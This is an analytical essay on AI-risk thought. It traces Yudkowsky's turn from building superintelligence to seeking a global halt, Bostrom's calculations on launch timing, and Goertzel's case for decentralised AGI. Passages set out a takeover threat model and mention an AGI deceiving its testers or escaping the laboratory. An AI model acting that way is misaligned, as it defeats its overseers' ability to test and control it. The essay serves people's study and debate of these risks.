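Yudkowsky knew that the truth he trusted machines to find might be bad for people, and he thought that human extinction might be the right outcome. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998). He gave a tamer account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, part of his memoirs, where he recalled having assumed that all movement towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger".

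### An argument with a zero in it

Yudkowsky reconstructed his early reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, and it can be written as an expected-value calculation. Suppose the probability that life has an objective meaning is p. If it does, building a superintelligence is worth B and not building one is worth N. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero. On average, building is then worth pB and not building is worth pN, so the choice depends only on whether B is larger than N, however small p is. Someone who thought B was larger could be almost certain that life was meaningless and still feel obliged to build a superintelligence.

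A doubt that seemed minor at first undid this argument. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled wondering in 2000 whether people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no objective meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute and would presumably rather live. If that preference counts, the outcome in which a superintelligence finds no moral truth is no longer worth zero. If the superintelligence would do people a harm D in that case, building it is worth pB − (1 − p)D, so whether to build it depends on p.

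Yudkowsky didn't yet draw such a large conclusion. He began to work out how programmers might give an AI a morality, as a backup in case superintelligences found no motives of their own, and this backup became Friendly AI.

### The Singularity Institute's first plan

Before he had this doubt, Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which set out how to build a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. It proposed an open-source project because he thought a mind was too complex for any single group to afford. Companies would first use the software as an intelligent debugger, and the profits would attract more people to improve it. An institute would raise money and run the final stage. He was prepared to fight AI regulation, or to evade the rules if they passed, and thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. He wrote that the safest path relied on "nobody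 outside the technophilic minority" hearing about the singularity and believing in it, though he doubted that it would stay quiet.

The Singularity Institute started in July 2000. By April 2001, Yudkowsky had dropped the open-source plan and decided that a private team would design the seed AI. He explained that a better understanding of the problem might let the team manage with fewer resources, but did not mention any danger in publishing the code.

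In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's design for Friendly AI. The machine had to stay friendly however much it improved, so designers couldn't rely on it being too stupid to escape a restriction or on it believing something false. He also hoped for a machine that could correct its makers. A "truly perfect" one would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was. In the table of contents he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment.

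Yudkowsky later thought he had changed far too little. He had accepted that AI might be dangerous, but he still wanted to start writing code as soon as the money arrived, and he repeated his old arguments against relinquishment. He also still thought scientific secrecy was villainous. He had not yet read how the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about research that could lead to an atomic bomb.

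### Intelligence as steering

Yudkowsky dates his real change of mind to late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the last part of it in 2003, and he admits he is unsure of the order of events. His 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* says he was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen without any thinking. He compared the effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw all three as "optimization processes", which push the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

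In his picture, an intelligent machine has a model that predicts the results of each action and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring them. It takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose its model correctly predicts that action A would leave a million paperclips and no people, while action B would leave a thousand paperclips and eight billion people. A machine whose rule counts paperclips chooses A, while one whose rule counts people chooses B. Both have the same model, and neither has made a mistake. Bostrom had made the same point in 1998 with his park-bench example.

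Intelligence therefore does not determine a machine's goals. Yudkowsky looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would certainly have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky sometimes concludes more from this argument than it proves. It shows that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but not how likely anyone is to build one. It also assumes that predicting and scoring are done by separate parts. In February 1999 he had argued that goals were "entirely unnecessary", because a mind's choices follow from everything it knows and so change as it learns. That may describe a trained neural network better than the machine with a utility function does. But it doesn't justify his old optimism, because nobody has a reason to expect that choices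 that change with learning will move towards human welfare.

Yudkowsky wrote in December 2004 that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Even Caplan (2016), an economist who expects no AI catastrophe, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" when he answered Yudkowsky's premises one at a time.

### From stopping himself to stopping everyone

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had realised he had to stop and admit he didn't know how to build a safe AI. AI researchers often told him that careless rivals would overtake them if they slowed down for safety, an argument he had once made himself. He now answered that he was "not being graded on a curve", because even the best project could still kill everyone.

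This answer depends on how hard the problem is. If a careful project has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a rival it cannot stop has a 90% chance, the careful project should go first. But going first hardly helps if both figures are close to 100%. Yudkowsky's view of the race therefore depends on his pessimism about the engineering.

In 2002 he had stopped only his own project, and he still hoped to build a superintelligence once he knew how. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) newly proposed that it should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. The 1999 plan had been to bring about an intelligence explosion, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk that one would cause a catastrophe.

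He was slower to trust governments. In 2008 he still thought the usual complaints about regulation were "more or less correct", though he had also lost his old faith in science and private industry. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), he doubted that any law could delay AI for long and imagined a secluded Manhattan Project instead.

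That hope depended on researchers understanding what they were building, because Friendly AI, as he had conceived it, meant choosing a machine's goals and knowing what its parts did. But the companies that took the lead trained enormous neural networks whose workings they couldn't explain. In December 2020 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told supporters that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably not solve the problem and should at least try to fail with more dignity. That June he published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons he expected every known approach to fail.

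Yudkowsky had once planned to move his project to build superintelligence abroad to escape regulation. In March 2023, he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to enforce it even at the risk of war, and wrote that they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

| | 1996–2000 | 2001–2002 | 2003–2016 | Since 2023 |
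|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would a superintelligence do? | Whatever is right | Probably what is right, with Friendly AI as a backup | Whatever its goals require | Kill everyone, if built with present methods |
| Who should build it? | Anyone, quickly | The Singularity Institute | A careful group, once it knows how | Nobody, for now |
| What should governments do? | Keep out | Keep out | Probably little that would help | Enforce a worldwide halt |

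### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares, the institute's president, and published it in September 2025. He was now asking the general public to demand a ban, although he had once hoped it would not hear about the singularity.

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world and steer it. Machines can have far more of it than people, because they can run faster, copy themselves and grow.
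2. Companies grow AIs and do not design them in detail. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read from the numbers what the machine will want.
3. Training on hard tasks produces machines that pursue goals, because planning and persistence help them succeed.
4. Those goals will not be the ones the trainers intended. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because it kept their ancestors alive, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories.
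5. A machine with strange goals would almost certainly get more of what it wanted without free and flourishing people. People use matter and energy, and they might build a rival.
6. A superintelligence would win the conflict, though nobody can say in advance exactly how.
7. Nobody can practise on a machine that is able to kill everyone. A method developed on weaker machines has to work the first time on the stronger one.
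8. If any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. Governments must therefore stop all of them.

Justifying the title takes more certainty than justifying the policy. If a reader gives each of the first seven steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all seven hold is about 21%. At 97% each, it is about 81%. But a 21% chance of human extinction would be ample reason to stop, if stopping were possible, so calling the title overconfident is not enough to refute the case for the policy.

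### Would a machine trained on human writing be alien?

Critics have attacked the fourth step most often. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they may pick up human concerns as well as facts. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Natural selection could shape only the genes that set up a brain, which then learned on its own, whereas a company can adjust the network itself after every example of bad behaviour.

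The objection resembles Bill Hibbard's answer to the smiley-face example, that a capable AI would classify things as people do. Yudkowsky had hoped for something similar in 2001. He wrote that people can tell at once that an AI would be unfriendly if it destroyed humanity to solve a mathematical problem, and that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might need few compromises in its design.

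His main answer now is that a machine may understand human values without caring about them, just as an actor can play a drunk convincingly while sober. He also argues that predicting a person's words is a different task from being that person. For example, a web page may list scrambled codes, each followed by the password that produced it. The page's writer only had to run a program to scramble each password, but a machine that has to predict the password from the code must crack the code. Such training rewards abilities that the writers never had. Companies then train their models further to complete tasks, which rewards success whether or not a person would have used the same method.

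Hibbard was right that machines could learn such distinctions. Today's models can easily explain the difference between a smiling picture and a happy person. This is evidence against the view that machines would misunderstand people, but we can infer little from it about what a much more capable machine would do with its understanding. Good behaviour is better evidence, though it becomes weaker as a machine gets better at working out what its testers want to see. Pope's argument gives a reason to expect some human concerns to survive training, but it doesn't show that enough of them would.

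A superintelligence might spare people if it cared about them even a little. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that supporting a few inefficient humans would take a trivial share of the universe's resources. Yudkowsky replied to a modern version of this argument in 2024 by comparing the superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is about $77, which he would not give to everyone who asked. This shows that the small size of a gift is no reason to give it when the giver doesn't care. But rich people do pay to protect wild animals they care about slightly, so the reply fails if training leaves a machine with even a slight concern for people, unless the machine would rather act on that concern in some way other than leaving them free.

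Other critics accept that the goals might be strange but deny that builders would get only one try. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk, complained that it relied on a sudden jump in ability without properly defending one. If machines improve gradually, each model gives its makers practice for the next. Yudkowsky answers that even with gradual progress, some machine will be the first able to defeat humanity, and its makers can't have tested their methods on it. Both points are true, and the open question is how much makers can learn about that machine from methods that worked on a slightly weaker one. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a much more sudden jump than the industry has seen so far.

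Another objection is that superintelligence may not be built with "present methods". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that some transhumanists think language models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be transparent and reason like a scientist. Its makers could then inspect its goals. The article expresses doubt about this. Also, if opaque machines design the transparent one, people will have to check work they may not be able to follow.

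### Smarter people first

Since 2023 Yudkowsky has wanted to use the time gained by a halt to make people more intelligent, by gene therapy, embryo selection or brain implants. He thinks that people far cleverer than today's best researchers might work out how to give an AI the right goals, or at least recognise a bad solution before trying it. They would also start with human emotions, so nobody would have to specify human values from scratch. In TIME he considered one exception to the halt, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but he would drop it if it complicated the ban.

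Although he now opposes building superintelligence, Yudkowsky still wants most of what he wanted in the 1990s. He wants gene therapy to make people smarter than any human who has ever lived, and he still regards death as an evil to abolish. His *Singularity Fun Theory* of 2002 dealt with how people could live forever without getting bored. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay by another writer, describes the community around him as driven by the quest to defeat death. He also kept the extropians' dislike of being managed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called himself "strongly individualistic" and recalled how painful it had been when others thought they knew better than he did. His estimate of what a superintelligence could do has hardly fallen, which is why losing his trust in its morals changed his politics so much.

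Yudkowsky now wants enhanced people to come before AI, the reverse of the order he wanted in 1999. He thought then that AI would be easier to build than enhanced people, and wanted it first for that reason. His present view is close to that of Den Otter and Eugene Leitl, who wanted people to improve themselves before the machines arrived. When Bostrom recommended caution in 1998, Yudkowsky asked whether it could ever be "better to be stupid than smart, with the world at stake". He would presumably still say no, but he now wants the extra intelligence to go to people.

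Yudkowsky himself had identified a problem with enhancement in 1996, when he proposed "Algernon's Law". It holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, since natural selection would otherwise have made it already. The law leaves some room for enhancement, because a brain that needs more food or makes birth harder was a serious handicap for early humans but is a much smaller one where people have plenty of food and access to surgery. The time enhancement would take is a bigger problem. A child born from a selected embryo in 2028 would be 25 in 2053, so unless gene therapy or implants worked on adults, the halt would have to last for decades while researchers found ways to train AI with less computing power.

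Enhanced people might also change their minds about what matters. Yudkowsky told Bostrom in 1998 that anyone who imposed fixed values on an AI would have to forbid human enhancement or impose the same values on enhanced people, because their goals could drift too. He now expects people to keep enough of their humanity as they become more intelligent. That hope is reasonable for modest improvements but much less certain for minds as far beyond ours as he thinks the problem may require.

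## Nick Bostrom and the cost of delaying superintelligence

Many people now alive would die during a halt long enough for Yudkowsky's enhanced researchers to grow up. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and transhumanists who expect a superintelligence to cure ageing count most of those deaths as a harm of waiting. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that safety matters so much more than speed that a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile. In 2026 he published calculations in which people should often accept a substantial risk of extinction to get superintelligence within a few years. The two conclusions differ mainly because he counted different people's interests in each.

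### Existential risk and the order of inventions

Extropians had argued about extinction for years without an agreed way to compare dangers. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers a world where everyone survives but technology never advances much further, so a permanent ban on AI could also count as an existential disaster.

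In 1998 Bostrom assumed that nobody would want to build a superintelligence with a foolish goal. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a computer to solve it. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He also rejected learning by trial and error for dangers of this kind.

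Bostrom's practical proposal was differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces to this paper. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence is ready first. For example, a cheap machine for making viruses does less harm if fast vaccines already exist. Bostrom thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial value, but could affect when it arrived and what arrived before it.

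This rule is hard to apply to superintelligence, which is a danger but might also protect people from other dangers. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky. If nanotechnology is a remote danger, as it now seems, the rule favours slowing AI and speeding up research on how to control it.

### The Transhumanist Declaration

The movement's official statement on risk, the 1998 Transhumanist Declaration, came before Bostrom's paper. Its drafters included Bostrom, More, Anders Sandberg, Eugene Leitl and den Otter. The Declaration says that people are more likely to turn technology to their advantage by embracing it than "if we try to ban or prohibit it". It says it would be tragic to lose the benefits through technophobia and "unnecessary prohibitions", and also tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced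 technology.

The word "unnecessary" allows that some prohibitions may be necessary, but the drafters did not say how to recognise them. This vagueness may explain how More and Leitl could both put their names to the text, even though Leitl was calling for a ban on critical AI research four years later.

Humanity+ adopted a revised Declaration in March 2009. It acknowledges realistic scenarios in which people lose most or all of what they value, and adds that "not all change is progress". It calls, in the same sentence, for heavy funding to reduce existential risks and to preserve life and health. It doesn't mention bans, or which of these goals should take priority if they conflict, as they would if the quickest way to cure ageing were to build a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

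### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had already answered that question for total utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness, no matter whose it is. He assumed the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. Every century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if future people have to be biological, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is more than 10¹³ lives a second.

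Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, despite the losses from delay, because extinction would lose the whole future and not just a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for only one billion, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of the total, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. He concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

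The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of extinction risk. Making AI one percentage point safer would then justify a delay of about a decade at most.

Bostrom also considered someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. For that person, extinction mainly means that everyone loses about 40 years of life. This is terrible, but he thought it comparable in importance to poverty and disease. The answer changes if people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the distant future, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of that below 1%. They would have to avoid dying of old age first, so speed would matter as well as safety. Bostrom didn't calculate the right balance between the two until 2026.

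### Where the 97% comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares had written that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replied that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compared developing superintelligence to an operation that might kill a patient with severe heart disease, who will certainly die without it, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette.

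His first model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, L1 the number they would have if it went well, and p the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building gives an average of (1 − p) × L1 years, so it is better than never building if

p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom used 40 years for L0, the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30. For L1, the figure with superintelligence, he assumed that medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even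 risk would be 33.3%.

In this model, p is the chance of extinction, not the chance that people lose control of the machine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests in a note that the tolerable chance of losing control could be even higher, plausibly 100%, because an uncontrolled machine might not kill everyone. But this higher risk would be tolerable only if the machine gave the survivors very long and decent lives, and a machine that doesn't care about people has no obvious reason to do so.

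The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If a person values each year 3% less than the one before, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it rises to 72%. Bostrom's tables are consistent with the 44% figure. With the 3% discount, equally good life and no progress in safety, the best choice in his model is to build at once if the risk is 20% and never to build if it is 50%.

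### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually. The practical choice is whether to launch it now or later, when it may be safer.

If the risk is 20% now and would be 10% after another ten years of research, launching now is better. In Bostrom's model, about 22% of people now alive would die during those ten years, so launching now gives an average of 1,120 more years of life and waiting gives about 990. If the risk is instead 50% now, launching gives only 700 years and waiting is better. All these options give far more than 40 years, so the 97% figure doesn't help in choosing between them.

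Bostrom assumed that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Another year's wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than it costs in deaths. About 2.5% of people die each year in the model. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the gain and the cost are equal when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would then make the launch about two percentage points safer, but about 2% of people would die who could have been saved. These are some of the best waiting times he calculated, without discounting:

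| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short if safety research achieves almost nothing, because waiting is then mostly pointless, or if it works very quickly, because it is soon finished. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and progress is slow but steady. Nobody knows which row of the table describes the world, so the model can't settle disagreements about how quickly safety research is progressing.

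The average also hides a conflict between the young and the old. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same calculation implies that someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with eight years left should want to launch immediately. Bostrom suggests giving extra weight to the worst off, who are often old or ill, and this shortens the wait. He rejects the view that a person who has lived to 70 has had a full life and gains little from more, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

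### A pause near the end

Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after AGI exists but before companies deploy it widely. Researchers can then test the system directly and use it to help with their work, whereas before it exists they have to guess what the dangerous system will be like. He expects their progress to be very fast for a few months, then slower as they run out of easy improvements.

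In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% for a year and 5% for five years, and stays at 2% after that. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months, rising to about 16 months if the risk would be 50%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

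In Bostrom's model, reaching AGI quickly matters as much as pausing afterward. In a similar scenario, where AGI would normally take ten years and the risk is 20%, the best policy is to build AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 16 months. Superintelligence would then launch almost nine years earlier than it otherwise would. This policy is best because the model assumes that people learn more from a few months with the actual system than from years without it.

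Most of the argument depends on that assumption, and nobody has measured it. The model also places all the danger at launch. If an AGI could deceive its testers or escape from the laboratory before then, the pause would be dangerous too, and hurrying to reach it would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that its makers can't practise on applies to the pause as well.

Safety tests would help if developers acted on the results. Bostrom modelled a policy under which developers launch sooner when tests go well and later when they go badly. In a scenario with AGI five years away and somewhat faster safety research, the policy doubled the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduced the average risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%.

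Bostrom would prefer the leading company to pause voluntarily and use up its lead over its rivals. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. Those longer pauses would require governments or rival companies to cooperate. He worries that a government pause might come too early, exempt the military or become permanent. He also fears that chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He still thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

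### If future people count

Bostrom left future generations out of the 2026 calculations and said that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider them. A simple extension of his first model can include them. It assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, and that humanity would continue at its present size for F more years, with or without superintelligence, unless the superintelligence kills everyone. Extinction then eliminates F years of future life for every person now alive, in addition to the years those people would lose themselves. Building is better than never building if p < (L1 − L0)/(L1 + F).

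| Years of humanity's future that count | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% |

These figures understate the case for superintelligence in one way, because they leave out any benefit to future generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise have a 20% chance of destroying itself, and a superintelligence would prevent that. Even someone who cared only about the distant future could then accept a risk of almost 20% from building it. A total utilitarian who wants humanity to settle other galaxies also has a strong reason not to give up superintelligence permanently.

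But someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival can accept a far longer delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the risk that builds up while waiting with the one-time risk of launching, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year and safety research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. The best time to launch, judged only by humanity's long-term survival, is then when the AI risk has fallen to just under 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years. With the same starting risk and rate of research, the best delay in Bostrom's model for people now alive is eight months.

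### Who consents to the operation

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, which More's Principles had made a condition of trying new ideas. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and if it fails, no other patient dies. Bostrom's argument gives only a reason why many people might agree to the launch of a superintelligence if asked.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a related objection when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on the forum LessWrong. He argued that counting healthy years of life leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he had considered affection for children, and that people also love their parents, who can't wait as long. He conceded that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

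Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. This is a strong objection to using the model as a complete moral theory, and Bostrom said he didn't endorse it as one. He thought it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions by giving votes to several moral theories. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a politician can favour current citizens and still think human extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths.

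Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, soon came close to doing so in *Import AI 445* (2026), where he headed his summary with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". Bostrom had written that his analysis didn't on its own support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström also read the paper as support for rushing, but in *Full speed ahead* he called such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he was 65, so he was concerned for his own survival as well as that of future generations.

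### Treating ageing without superintelligence

Max More argued in 2000 that ageing and death are a "serial extinction". They are a reason not to delay AI only if AI would end them sooner than other research would. More has since added that forecast, and regards AGI as the best hope of defeating ageing.

David Wood, who chairs London Futurists, disputes the forecast. His *Solving aging* (2024) compared building AI first with developing biological treatments now. In *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026), he argued that people accept reckless AI development partly because they have given up hope of treating ageing any other way, so credible progress against ageing should make them less willing to take that risk.

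Wood wants to repair the damage that builds up in the body without having to understand everything that causes it. He thinks existing AI is good enough to help, and that researchers mainly lack data on how treatments work together. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which he directs, aims to provide that data by testing combinations on ordinary mice. The mice would start treatment at 18 months, when they usually have about a year left to live, and the goal is to at least double that remaining time. The first project ran from 2023 to 2025 and combined four treatments. Their effects added up but fell short of the goal. A second project will combine eight treatments.

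Wood was asking readers for donations, and treatments that work in mice often fail in people. His illustrative timetable is fairly modest, with routine treatments making older people biologically five years younger by 2035 and ten years younger by 2040. If that raised average remaining life from 40 years to 50, Bostrom's break-even risk would fall only from 97.1% to 96.4%.

The effect on timing could be much larger, and on this Bostrom largely agrees with Wood. He imagines that people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer people would die during the wait than die in ten years at present rates. The treatment wouldn't have to exist yet, since a well-founded expectation of it would raise people's life expectancy. A convincing result in mice might therefore change how long it makes sense to wait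 before any person benefits from the treatment.

Treatments that stop ageing wouldn't justify waiting forever. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where AGI already exists and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates and 6.3 years if people had already stopped ageing. After a few years, safety research slows so much that waiting longer gains little.

Wood's claim about motives is less certain. He offers no survey of AI developers, and he accepts that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries also drive them. A company competing for customers would probably keep hurrying even if ageing were cured. But a cure would weaken the best moral argument for hurrying, and voters who expected another 60 healthy years might demand more caution from governments.

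### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the premises behind most of this work. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. They consider Bostrom's 2002 and 2003 papers its clearest statements.

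Cremer and Kemp argue that hardly anyone shares all three beliefs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were male and the median age was in the early thirties. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress is an existential disaster, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this absurd. They want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from what would make a good future, and the public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

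Cremer and Kemp also criticise differential technological development. To follow it, governments would have to work out which technologies will be dangerous before anyone has built them, and then speed up or slow down many connected fields. Cremer and Kemp don't see why this should be easier than a ban or a moratorium. They suspect that Bostrom and others assume technology can't be stopped, and point out that a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on weather modification as a weapon. This is a fair reply to the claim that bans never work, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which has far more commercial value than weather weapons had.

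Bostrom has a partial answer to the charge that his premises are unrepresentative. He told his LessWrong critics that if ethics is complicated, it may help to work out the implications of one position at a time. In the 2026 paper he does this without total utilitarianism or longtermism, and he recommends more haste than he did in the 2003 paper. Dropping the premises that Cremer and Kemp find strangest doesn't automatically lead to caution, because concern for trillions of possible descendants was Bostrom's strongest reason to wait.

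Cremer and Kemp's objection to transhumanism still applies, because Bostrom's 2026 results depend heavily on people wanting to live for 1,400 years. So does their complaint that precise calculations make guesses about unknown probabilities look scientific. Bostrom's tables are most useful for showing people what follows from their own guesses. Philosophers normally work through one position at a time, but that doesn't settle who should choose between the positions when everyone bears the risk. In the public deliberations Cremer and Kemp want, an 80-year-old with heart disease and a healthy student could use the same table and reasonably vote for different dates for launching superintelligence.

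## Ben Goertzel's case for open and decentralised AGI

Ben Goertzel wants superintelligence to have code that anyone can read and to run on a worldwide network of computers that nobody owns. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate, he told Shapira that the Extropians list had annoyed him at first because its members all seemed to be right-wing libertarians and he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist". By then he already thought that AI should run on many machines without a central controller, as the internet does. Yudkowsky once visited Webmind, Goertzel's first AI company, and gave a talk on why its staff should stop their work.

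The Singularity Institute still helped to start Goertzel's best-known project, OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build AGI. In 2008 the Institute and his company Novamente gave OpenCog its first funding, and he took the title of director of research at the Institute. The Institute later dropped OpenCog, but *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011) still lists him as an adviser to the Institute and chairman of Humanity+.

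### The Scary Idea

In October 2010 Goertzel published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute had been telling him on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He defines the Scary Idea, in the copy on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) website, as the claim that building advanced AGI without a design proved safe in advance is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might end the human race but objected to calling it "highly likely".

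He complained that nobody had set out the argument clearly, so he reconstructed it from four premises and answered each one.

1. *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.* Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other minds.
2. *Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for them.* He disagreed, because human values have always changed and already take many forms.
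3. *A hard takeoff is fairly likely once a machine reaches a certain level, and people could hardly stop it.* He thought it very unlikely until a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.
4. *A hard takeoff from a machine without proven safety would very probably be disastrous.* He had no firm view. He thought the odds depended on features of the machine that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems.

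These doubts are a good answer to the claim that doom is "highly likely", but they don't show that the risk is small. Goertzel has never offered a serious estimate. When Shapira asked him for his probability of doom, he chose π percent because π is a nice number. Someone who can't estimate a risk has no grounds for treating it as minor, although Goertzel would add that nobody can estimate the risk of going without AGI either.

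He also doubted that anyone could provide the proof of safety. A proof about an ideal computer applies to a real one only if current physics is right, and nobody knows how to express "safety" as an exact mathematical goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any mind efficient enough to build would be partly unpredictable, in which case waiting for a proof would mean never building AGI.

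### The Institute's replies

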